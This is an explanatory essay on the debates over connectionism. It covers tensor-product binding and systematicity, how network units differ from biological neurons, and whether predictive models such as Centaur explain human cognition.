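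Networks usually represent two things at once by adding their patterns, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same pattern. For example, if the pattern for John is (1, 0) and the pattern for Mary is (0, 1), then John plus Mary is (1, 1), and so is Mary plus John. We can leave out "loves" because it is the same in both sentences.

Smolensky's solution gives the roles patterns too, and binds each name to its role by multiplication. For example, the agent could be (1, 0) and the patient (0, 1). The network has a grid of binding units, one for every pairing of a name unit with a role unit, and each binding unit's activation is the product of their activations. Mathematicians call this grid a tensor product. The network then adds the grids for the two bindings, so "John loves Mary" is John × agent plus Mary × patient, and "Mary loves John" is Mary × agent plus John × patient.

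| | "John loves Mary": agent unit | "John loves Mary": patient unit | "Mary loves John": agent unit | "Mary loves John": patient unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name unit (on for John) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second name unit (on for Mary) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two sentences now have different grids. To find the agent, we multiply the entries in each row by the matching entries in the agent pattern, (1, 0), and add up the products for that row. For "John loves Mary" this gives 1 for the top row and 0 for the bottom row, which is the pattern for John. For "Mary loves John" it gives (0, 1), the pattern for Mary.

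With these patterns, each binding unit stands for one person in one role, so the grid resembles the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. Distributed role patterns remove the resemblance. If the agent is (1, 1) and the patient is (1, −1), "John loves Mary" has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and "Mary loves John" has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). All four units are active in both sentences, and no unit stands for the agent. We can still recover the agent by adding the two numbers in each row and halving the result, which gives (1, 0) for "John loves Mary" and (0, 1) for "Mary loves John".

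Smolensky proved that the network can recover every name exactly if the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many role units as roles. If there are more roles than role units, the network recovers the right name mixed with some of the others.

The method also handles two clauses, since the network can treat "agent of the first clause" as a role with its own pattern, built by multiplying simpler patterns. But the network becomes large, because a hundred name units and ten role units need a thousand binding units, and each further level of nesting multiplies the number again.

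Smolensky's construction refutes one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims, that nobody had given any indication of how a connectionist architecture could do what structured symbols do. Whether it escapes the dilemma depends on what the network does with the patterns. Smolensky did not want networks merely to implement symbolic systems, because the result might be faster and tolerate more hardware faults but would be "just as brittle". In his view, symbolic descriptions of what a network processes are often useful, but the processing itself is ordinary connectionist processing, in which many units satisfy many soft constraints at once.

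### Working on a sentence without unpacking it

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. One of their objections was that the parts of a tensor product are not actually present in it. Writing down "John loves Mary" includes writing down "John". The grid with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) doesn't contain a separate copy of the pattern for John, although we can calculate that pattern from it. They argued that a process can respond to the structure of a representation only if the parts are explicitly present.

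If they were right, a network would have to extract John and Mary before doing anything that depends on who loves whom. It would then be much like a classical machine built in an unusual medium. The philosopher David Chalmers had built a network that skips this step, and he used it as a counterexample in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993).

Chalmers began with a type of encoder that the computer scientist Jordan Pollack had designed. It had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units, and it learned to reproduce its input as its output. The input was three patterns of 13 units each, such as the words of a short sentence, which the hidden layer had to compress into a single pattern of 13 units. That pattern could then serve as one of three new inputs, so the encoder could encode phrases inside sentences. Five choices for each of subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences,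 such as "John loves Michael", and 125 matching passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". The encoder learned to compress and restore all 250.

A separate network then learned to turn the compressed pattern for an active sentence directly into the compressed pattern for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences, and its output decoded to the correct passive every time. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, also worked in every case. The transformation network never extracted the pattern for John or Michael.

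This is good evidence against the claim that structure-sensitive processing needs explicit parts, but much weaker evidence about people. The encoder had already seen every sentence, and when Chalmers trained it on only a sample, it encoded the rest poorly. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the patterns chosen for the individual words and reports perfect generalisation with better ones. The transformation network had also been trained on 60% of the possible sentences, which almost certainly included every name in every position. Chalmers acknowledged that people need far less exposure, and offered the network only as proof that such a system can exist. A later section covers whether networks can do better with less help.

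Chalmers also objected on logical grounds that the 1988 argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn start with networks that have one unit per concept, show that these lack structured meanings, and then say that distributing each concept over many units makes no difference. But every network uses either one unit per concept or many. The argument would therefore rule out structured meanings in any network, including one that simulates a computer, yet Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that such a network can have them.

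Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails when it moves from single units to distributed patterns. They were right that spreading a concept over many units doesn't by itself give it parts, but it doesn't prevent the concept from having parts either. According to Chalmers, their mistake was to assume that each concept has its own fixed units. In a tensor product, and in Pollack's encoder, the pattern that John contributes changes with John's role.

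The objection weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument more than their position. One can still consistently hold that a network can have structured thoughts only by implementing a classical system, but they needed a separate argument to rule out other ways. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes roughly this view. It agrees that the 1988 argument fails, but holds that the counterexamples of Smolensky and Chalmers don't refute its conclusion.

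### Why minds must be systematic

Another reply from Fodor and McLaughlin does not depend on whether the parts are explicit. They granted that someone might wire a network to be systematic. The real problem, they wrote in a passage that Chalmers quotes, is to explain "how it could be a law that cognitive capacities are systematic". The same architecture would also allow a network that can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans. If systematicity depends on how the modeller happened to wire or train the network, the architecture doesn't explain why we never meet people who lack it.

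Chalmers answered that the unsystematic networks are the wrong models. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks that this makes human systematicity an accident. The question is whether a brain would still become systematic if it grew up in different circumstances. On this view, connectionists need to identify a property of networks that guarantees systematicity and explain why normal development reliably produces networks with that property. Chalmers thought that they had identified the property but had not explained its development. This is an important concession, because the guarantee in Chalmers's own model came from the training set.

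Another reply is that classical architectures don't guarantee systematicity either, as Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Robert Hadley all argued in 1997. For example, a symbolic grammar might build sentences from a subject, "loves" and an object, with "John" as the only subject and "Mary" as the only object. This grammar is fully classical, since it has symbols, parts and rules that apply to structure, but it can produce "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid this result by assuming that subjects and objects belong to the same category, the noun phrase. They support the assumption with evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never treat noun phrases differently in the two positions. But this fact about children doesn't follow from the idea that thought is symbolic.

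So classical and connectionist theories both need an extra assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that classical architectures clearly cannot meet Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for a law, and that nobody has yet found a weaker demand that classical architectures can meet and connectionist ones can't. Networks don't meet the strict demand either, and Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis were correct.

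The classical theory might still be more economical. A grammar with one category for noun phrases is simpler than a grammar with two, so a mind that prefers simple grammars will tend to be systematic. But tensor products have a similar advantage. Once a network has patterns for John, Mary, agent and patient, it can represent either person as the agent and the other as the patient without learning anything new, and blocking one of these combinations would take extra machinery. The systematicity argument is therefore strongest against networks that have no general way to bind a filler to a role, including most models of the 1980s. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still argued that Smolensky's tensor-product solution didn't work.

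### Radical and implementational connectionists

The dilemma threatens only connectionists who want to replace the classical theory. Implementational connectionists accept that the mind is a symbol processor at an abstract level of description, and think it is a network at a lower level. They see their job as finding out how networks can process symbols. Radical connectionists hold that symbolic processing was a bad guess about how the mind works, and want to remove it from cognitive science.

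Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to implementational connectionism, but they thought it was much less exciting than its supporters hoped. A computer is physically a network of threshold-like elements passing signals to one another, and nobody infers from this that its programs work by association. They gave similar answers to arguments based on the slowness of neurons and the gradual loss of abilities after damage. For example, a symbolic system can activate rules to different degrees when their conditions are only partly met. Features like these may be evidence of how the brain implements symbols, but not of what the symbols themselves are like.

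This is a fair reply to arguments that rest only on speed or gradedness. It is less convincing where a network's details predict particular errors, as in the models of reading and dyslexia, because the supposedly irrelevant details then explain the psychological data. A classical theorist can add similar mechanisms, but they then become part of the psychological theory.

Chalmers questioned whether implementing symbols would make connectionism a "mere" implementation. He imagined two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or accept it, in which case their theories would just implement behaviourism. The behaviourists' mistake is to treat conditioning as the whole of the mind. Sentence structure is likewise only part of cognition, so a network might handle it in a nearly classical way and still offer a new account of perception, memory,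 categorisation and motor control.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had partly allowed for this. One option they left connectionists was to abandon networks as a general theory of cognition and use them only to explain processes that amount to statistical inference. They doubted that much of cognition is like that, and cited Pinker and Alan Prince's criticism of the past-tense network, which a later section examines. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the mind each theory covers, which arguments about John and Mary cannot settle.

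Many models don't fit neatly into either camp. Some combine networks with components that behave like a classical memory. Chris Eliasmith's large-scale brain models use compressed patterns called semantic pointers, which have some features of symbols bound to roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, given such hybrids, whether the brain processes symbols may be a matter of degree.

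### The language of thought as an empirical hypothesis

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum restated the symbolic case in 2023, in an article called *The Best Game in Town*. They relied mainly on experimental evidence about the format of mental representations, and they broke the idea of a language of thought into six properties:

- Representations have discrete parts.
- A role is independent of whatever fills it.
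- Representations combine predicates with arguments, as "loves" combines with John and Mary.
- There are logical operators, such as "not" and "or".
- Many different kinds of inference can use the same representation.
- Contents can be abstract.

These properties could logically occur separately, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claimed that they occur together in visual perception, in infants and animals without language, and in fast, automatic thinking. If so, a shared language-like format is a good explanation, and that format cannot be a by-product of learning to speak.

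Some evidence comes from tasks in which a reward is hidden in one of two cups. An animal or infant sees that one cup is empty and goes to the other. This could be a logical inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". The developmental psychologist Susan Carey replied that there is no good evidence of such reasoning in creatures without language. A creature that treats each cup as a possible hiding place, and stops considering the empty one, would make the same choice without any symbol for "or". The philosopher Ned Block objected that the evidence from vision concerns working memory for what people have seen, and that perception itself has a picture-like format.

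These replies matter because the case depends on finding the properties together. If infants represent objects with discrete parts but have no logical operators, they have something less than a language of thought. Networks can also have some of the properties without the others. Tensor products, for instance, make roles independent of their fillers by construction but don't need discrete parts. Iris Oved and colleagues accepted that some mental representations are language-like, but argued that a complete theory needs both these and neural networks.

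## The case that network units are too unlike neurons

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that facts about neurons could reveal only how the brain implements its symbols. Critics from neuroscience made almost the opposite complaint, that connectionists talked about the brain but took too little account of its biology. The best-known version came from Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA before he turned to studying the brain.

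Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, judged most neural networks "unrealistic in important respects". Backpropagation was a prime example, for reasons that a later section examines. He was writing at the height of the revival. According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, places like Caltech were turning graduate students away from neural network courses, and a study for the US defence research agency DARPA had suggested spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years. Crick had himself co-written a chapter on the cerebral cortex for *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and he found the properties of the new algorithms remarkable. He cited one network that learned to pronounce English text and another that learned to locate objects in space, whose hidden units came to respond much like neurons in a monkey's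 parietal cortex.

Crick wanted modellers to look inside the brain, both to find ideas and to test them. In a later passage that Information Philosopher's *Francis Crick* reproduces, he called it premature to describe the brain's workings with "just a black-box approach", especially in the vocabulary of digital computers. Many different networks can produce the same behaviour, so evidence from inside the brain is an obvious way to choose among them.

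### What neurons do and units don't

Neurons mostly communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses of roughly constant size. Modellers usually treat a unit's activation as a firing rate, which ignores when each spike occurs. The science historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, gives the example of a maggot neuron that fires faster the more the body stretches. This is a good objection to the on-off neurons of McCulloch and Pitts, but a unit with graded activation can easily represent the changing firing rate.

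The harder cases are networks that compute with the timing of spikes. The network for exclusive-or in the first section needed a negative weight to keep the output off when both inputs were on. *Spatial features of synaptic adaptation affecting learning performance* describes a spiking network that computes the same function with only excitatory neurons. The output neuron fires only if a certain neuron before it fires twice. When only one input is on, that neuron receives two well-spaced signals and fires twice. When both are on, the second signal arrives one step earlier, while the neuron is still recovering from its first spike, so it fires only once and the output stays off.

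Connectionist units also break Dale's law. Unit 1 of the Hopfield network described earlier excites unit 3 and inhibits unit 6. A neuron in the cortex typically does one or the other, because it releases either glutamate, which excites, or GABA, which inhibits. A modeller can follow the rule by having unit 1 excite an extra unit that inhibits unit 6, which adds a slight delay. The rule therefore limits how a network can be wired much more than what it can compute.

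Neurons come in many types, while the units in a network layer are usually identical. Neurons differ, for example, in timescale, which is roughly how long a neuron's activity carries a trace of past input. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* suggests that a neuron's timescale depends partly on the mix of receptors at its synapses. A population with a range of timescales could track fast and slow events at once, an ability that identical units have to get from their connections.

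Those connections often run only forward in artificial networks, whereas the cortex has many lateral connections within an area and feedback connections from later areas to earlier ones. Such loops can give a network a memory, as they did in Jeffrey Elman's networks. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) notes that this memory can hold recent input in compressed form.

Standard neural networks leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread more widely and act more slowly than ordinary neurotransmitters, over seconds to minutes. In effect they change the strength of many connections at once, so the same wiring can do different jobs at different times. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network." That seems too strong, since a modeller can add a signal that rescales a group of weights, and Srikanth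 Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University has proposed giving networks something like neuromodulation to help them keep learning.

Finally, the brain runs on about 20 watts. Spikes and strong synapses use a lot of energy, but a simulated network has no energy constraint unless the modeller adds one. The gap in energy use between brains and networks is hard to measure fairly because it's unclear whether hundreds of millions of years of evolution should count as part of the brain's training.

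### One neuron as a deep network

A network unit just sums its weighted inputs, but a real neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that do some computing of their own. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, takes a network of at least two layers. The hidden units represent the branches and the output unit represents the cell body. The review also describes dendrites that respond most when their input just reaches threshold and less when it is stronger. Such a dendrite can compute exclusive-or on its own, because either input alone produces a large response and both together produce a small one.

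David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London went further in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, published in 2021. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex would turn its inputs into output spikes. They needed a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

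NMDA receptors make a neuron's response to several inputs at once larger than the sum of its responses to each alone. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* reports that two weak inputs can make a simulated neuron fire if they arrive close together and its synapses have these receptors. Much of the neuron's complexity therefore comes from how it combines inputs, which a connectionist unit reduces to addition.

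The figure of five to eight layers needs careful interpretation. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues, with 9.2 million adjustable parameters, did little better than one with four layers. The paper's own four-layer network had 31 million parameters, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1, so the size of a network partly reflects the precision of the imitation. The depth needed to imitate something is also a poor measure of how much useful computation it does, since imitating a dripping tap might take a large network too.

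Even if we take the result at face value, it is a bigger problem for the idea that one unit stands for one neuron than for connectionism as a whole. If each neuron behaves like a small network, the brain is still a network, but with many more units than cells.

### Which details change the computation

Every model leaves things out, and a perfect copy of the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain. So a critic who lists the details that network units lack also has to show that at least one of them changes what the system computes or how it computes it.

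Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, make this reply most carefully. They distinguish details that *constrain* which algorithms a brain can use from details that merely *serve* whatever algorithm it does use. In a computer, memory size is a constraint because it rules out some programs, whereas the treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't determine which programs the chip can run. Whittington and Dorrell think most biological details only serve the algorithm, and cite models of the cerebellum, dopamine and the sense of direction that explain the activity of single neurons while leaving out spike timing, dendrites and nearly everything else.

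They think two simple details do matter: a firing rate can't be negative, and firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons represent two independent quantities, x and y, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. One neuron could represent x and the other y, with an average total activity of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Or one could represent the sum x + y and the other the difference x − y. The difference can be as low as −1, so we add 1 to keep the rate from going negative. If we then divide both by √2, so that they vary as much as x and y do, the average total activity is about 1.41. The mixed code carries the same information but uses 41% more activity.

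To save energy, the brain should therefore represent different quantities in different neurons. That might be why it has specialised cells such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. How much energy this saves depends on the task. If x is never low when y is high, the difference needs a smaller correction, so the mixed code uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell use similar reasoning to explain when the regular pattern of grid cells warps towards a reward.

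They are less sure about what to leave out. They list ion channels, spikes, dendrites and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the details that matter less in most known cases, but they note exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of their spikes, and admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence concerns the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. In vision, researchers often don't know what algorithm the brain uses, so they can't tell which details constrain it. Some of the successes involve very simple algorithms, such as adding up movements to keep track of a direction, where we'd expect a crude unit to be good enough.

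### Adding one detail at a time

A better test is to add a biological detail to a network and see whether the network behaves more like a brain. Recurrence has the best record. In 2019, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of objects, and compared it with recurrent and feedforward networks that had the same number of parameters. The recurrent networks were clearly better at capturing how the activity changed over the first 300 milliseconds.

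In the same year, Kohitij Kar and colleagues found hundreds of images in which primates recognised the object but feedforward networks usually failed. For these images, the information needed to identify the object took about 30 milliseconds longer to emerge in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, and feedforward networks predicted this late activity poorly. Recurrent networks predicted it better, but so did very deep feedforward networks. This makes sense because running a loop several times is equivalent to passing the signal through several layers with the same weights. The brain may be using loops to get depth out of a limited number of neurons. If so, a deep feedforward network could perform roughly the right computation with the wrong wiring.

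Adding an external memory to a network can change the solution it learns. Recurrent networks that have to remember arbitrary sequences learn to hold each item in its own slot, much as prefrontal cortex seems to. Whittington and Dorrell report that when such networks also have an external memory, such as a Hopfield network, they instead learn to keep track of their position, as the hippocampus and nearby regions do.

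The evidence on Dale's law is more modest. Modellers usually ignore the law because it makes networks learn worse, but Jonathan Cornford and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units can learn just as well if the inhibition is arranged as in some brain circuits. They measured only learning, so we can't tell from this result whether such networks match the brain better. The same limitation applies to preliminary work from 2024, in which Ramaswamy's group improved learning by letting artificial neurons fire at different rates.

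The most useful recent result on spikes comes from networks that don't produce them. In 2025, *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reported that networks trained only to recognise speech were good at predicting the number of spikes in squirrel monkeys, in periods as short as 20 milliseconds. For some recording sites, they explained essentially all the variation that any model could. Modellers therefore don't need spiking units to predict neurons at this resolution, though this test would miss effects that depend on differences of a millisecond or two.

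Energy costs can determine which algorithm a network learns. In a version of exclusive-or that Devon Jarvis and colleagues devised, a third input is Δ for one answer and −Δ for the other, so it reveals the answer directly. Trained networks use this input when Δ is large, but when Δ is small they solve the original problem, with one hidden unit for each of the four cases. Jarvis and colleagues attribute this switch to which solution the network learns faster, but Whittington and Dorrell get the same switch from energy costs.

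A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the original inputs and the answers are all 1 or −1, and that the penalty on a solution is the sum of its squared weights. A unit that reads the clue needs an incoming and an outgoing weight that multiply to 1/Δ, so a pair of such units has a penalty of at least 4/Δ. The four-unit solution has a penalty of about 5.7 however small the clue is. Using the clue therefore has a lower penalty when Δ is 1 (4 versus 5.7) and a higher one when Δ is 0.5 (8 versus 5.7). This is a toy problem with no brain data behind it, but it is a clear example of a biological detail that changes the algorithm.

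### Two reactions to a widening gap

While some researchers add biology to networks, engineers have mostly moved away from it. The transformers behind today's language models have no recurrent connections. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that they manage without an internal working memory by taking in a longer input at each step. They also tag each word with its position because they have no internal way to track time. Their attention mechanism multiplies two patterns of activity together, which is awkward to do with neurons.

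The essay accepts this as natural. Computer science developed independently after the 1940s without suffering for it, and the essay expects AI to do the same and to contribute more to neuroscience than it gains in return. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris similarly told Quanta Magazine that AI is finding "new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

Others want to make networks more like the brain. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called for investment in NeuroAI, which combines neuroscience and AI, to speed up progress in AI. Gardner, in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, suggests that networks closer to real neurons might solve more of the kinds of problems the brain evolved to solve. Ramaswamy also wants more biological detail, but only up to a "sweet spot", because each added detail takes computing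 power.

David Sussillo, who co-wrote the 2022 appeal, has worked on both sides of the divergence, spending almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him published on 27 October, traces the two fields' separate paths and asks where they might still meet. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), a citation analysis published a day earlier, found a real and growing connection between the fields, though The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page also calls it "narrow and tool-heavy".

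Although a language model doesn't have to resemble a brain to be useful to engineers, the differences between network units and neurons matter to researchers who use the model to explain how people understand language. Part of its success may come from operations that neurons can't easily perform. Jenelle Feather, a computational neuroscientist, nevertheless told Quanta Magazine that current AI systems resemble some parts of the brain much more closely than earlier models did. The similarity is in what the networks do and how their activity is organised, as their units are no more like neurons than they were in 1989.

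## The case that networks predict without explaining

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the cognitive psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network that reproduces people's behaviour is not yet a theory of that behaviour, because nobody can say which of the network's features account for the match. More realistic units would not answer this objection.

The main example was Seidenberg and McClelland's network for reading aloud, which has more than 170,000 weights. Seidenberg and McClelland could say that the network had learned regularities in how English spelling relates to sound. A theory of reading would also have to specify those regularities and how they combine to give HAVE and GAVE different vowels. They had also made many modelling choices, such as coding letters in groups of three and using 200 hidden units. The network's success didn't show which of these choices were claims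 about readers and which were made for convenience.

The model's later history supports only part of this complaint. The groups of three turned out to be why the network read made-up words badly, and nobody could have known this from its successes. But Plaut and colleagues discovered it by changing the code and training a new network, so modellers can learn which features matter if they are willing to build several versions.

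McCloskey thought psychologists should keep using networks, but in the way biologists use animals, as simpler systems to experiment on. Researchers can learn things from rats that help them build a theory of human memory, though a rat is not itself such a theory.

We can also inspect every unit and weight in a network, which we can't do with a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording gave a reason to doubt that this access is enough. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the 6502, a chip from early Atari and Apple machines, and studied it with neuroscientists' methods, treating three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

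One method was to remove transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to different brain areas. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, because they do some simple operation that the other games don't need. Calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, much as the activity of visual neurons does, but we can learn little from this about what they do. None of the methods revealed what an engineer would want to know, such as how the chip moves numbers between its registers and its arithmetic unit.

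The chip is a harsh test because it has much less redundancy than a brain and the study examined only three behaviours, all of them games. Someone who could write new programs for it would learn more. But the study shows that complete data and standard analyses can produce plausible findings about a system without explaining how it works.

### What a good match shows

In 2023 Guest and Martin examined the reasoning behind many comparisons of networks with brains. Researchers often start from the premise that a model that works like the brain will match the data, then conclude from a match that the model works like the brain. This is a fallacy, because a model could match the data for another reason, just as a street can be wet because someone washed it and not because it rained. The premise does validly imply that a model that fails to match the data does not work like the brain.

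Scientists rarely have deductive proof, and a match can still be evidence. It is stronger evidence if models that work differently from the brain would be unlikely to match. Suppose we think a model has a 20% chance of working like the brain, and that it would certainly match if it did. If only one in ten of the wrong models would also match, a match raises that chance to about 71%. If nine in ten would, it rises to only about 22%. The main question is therefore whether researchers have chosen tests that wrong models would fail.

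In their 2025 metatheory, Guest and Martin argue that connectionists' goals changed around 2010, when deep learning took off. Before then, they say, modellers mainly used networks to work out what their theories implied. McClelland wrote in 2009 that models are tools for this purpose, and that a good fit never shows that a model is the true explanation. Modern connectionists more often treat prediction as the goal itself. Jonas Kubilius wrote in 2018 that understanding a phenomenon means, first and foremost, being able to predict all the variation in the data that any model could explain. Guest and Martin also see a conflict of interest, since the technology industry funds some of the science and keeps many models' code and training data private.

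The division is rough. Doerig and colleagues belong to the modern period, but they use networks to test hypotheses, much as the classical modellers did.

### Centaur

Centaur, a model of human behaviour in psychology experiments, is the clearest recent case of prediction without an obvious theory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They transcribed 160 experiments into plain English, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. Each transcript gives the instructions, followed by one participant's session, trial by trial. In one experiment, a participant learns which trees grow well in which garden by accepting or rejecting them and seeing how many points they earn.

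The researchers kept Llama's weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to better predict what participants chose. They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Centaur, the resulting model, assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the options that test participants chose. Existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task, averaged 57%, and Llama without the extra training averaged 56%.

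Centaur did better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had one. Critics usually give the result as 159 of 160, but some experiments had no cognitive model to compare it with.

Centaur also did well on experiments it had not been trained on. One was a familiar learning task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another offered three options, while the versions in the training data had either two or at least four. In the three-option task, Centaur gave people's choices a probability of 66%, compared with 38% for the rival cognitive model and 33% for random guessing. But the rival's parameters came from a two-option version, so this was a hard test for it. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans slightly better than Llama's did.

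Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. They do not say that it is one already.

### How Centaur fails

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Binz and colleagues had not tested the model severely, that it lacks the most basic limits of human thinking, and that even a perfect imitation would not give psychologists an explanation.

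The lack of limits is clearest in memory. In a digit-span task, people repeat a list of digits they have just heard or seen, and most adults start to fail at around seven. Bowers (2025) reported in social media posts that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond on a reaction-time task when told to, which is far too fast for a person.

The digit result is unsurprising, because a language model can consult the whole list while it produces its answer. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares many language models with people, found a similar mismatch. The models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but they reversed three digits correctly 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as able to simulate behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in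 words. Recalling a long list of digits is such an experiment, so their claim covers it even if nobody trained Centaur on lists that long.

Other critics doubted that Centaur uses the instructions at all. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. Centaur might have inferred the task from what remained, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it fitted people best and changed the input in three ways.

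| Change to the input | Centaur compared with the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Remove the instructions, keep the record of trials | Better on all four tasks |
| Replace the instructions with an order to always answer J | Better on all four tasks |
| Remove everything except the participant's past choices | Better on two of four tasks |

In the second condition, a model that followed the instructions would have answered J every time and fitted people's answers badly. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate answers. They add that the model did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it uses some of the context.

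The second condition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record that follows the order to answer J shows that the participant often didn't. Anyone predicting that participant's next choice would reasonably assume that the order has no effect. The third condition is more troubling because it contains nothing about the task. People do have habits of repeating or alternating their choices, but predicting those habits tells us little about how people learn which trees to plant.

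This condition also suggests that the original comparison favoured Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, so these models could not adjust to a new person's habits. Centaur could pick up those habits from the person's earlier choices. Part of its advantage may therefore come from using more information about each person rather than from a better account of the task.

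Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested several language models that had access to information about the task but no special training on human choices. On a standard learning task, these models came close to Centaur's fit, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Some also matched brain scans about as well as Centaur did. If models trained very differently get similar scores, the scores are poor evidence for any particular account of how people think.

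Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people. An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but the aeroplane doesn't flap its wings. They accept that no model can copy everything, and repeat Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. They want a model with enough of the right constraints at the level it is supposed to explain.

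*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, arguing that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour but cannot become a unified theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanisms of cognition. The claim seems too strong if it means that Centaur cannot help anyone find such a theory.

### The defence: a guide to better theories

Binz and colleagues' best answer is a case study. In an earlier experiment, participants had chosen between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, and prompted it to explain the choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which fitted the data better than the three strategies in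 the original study.

Centaur still fitted much better, scoring 72.5 against the new rule's 181.7 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The researchers found that in every choice that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. People were evidently weighing the number of ratings against the experts' reliability, not just using reliability to break ties. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

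This answers part of McCloskey's objection. The result is a short, readable model whose every part has a meaning. Centaur's predictions helped to find it by showing how much of the behaviour was predictable and which cases the simple rule got wrong. The explanation comes from the small model, with Centaur used as a measuring instrument. The method requires only that Centaur's predictions be accurate in the experiment at hand, which Liu and Ding's results don't contradict. Centaur doesn't also have to think like a person.

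Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of participants to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has sped up work in chemistry. Researchers could try out experiments on the simulator before paying people to take part. The failures with digits and reaction times matter a lot for this use, because a new experiment often goes beyond the conditions in the old data.

### Whether prediction comes first

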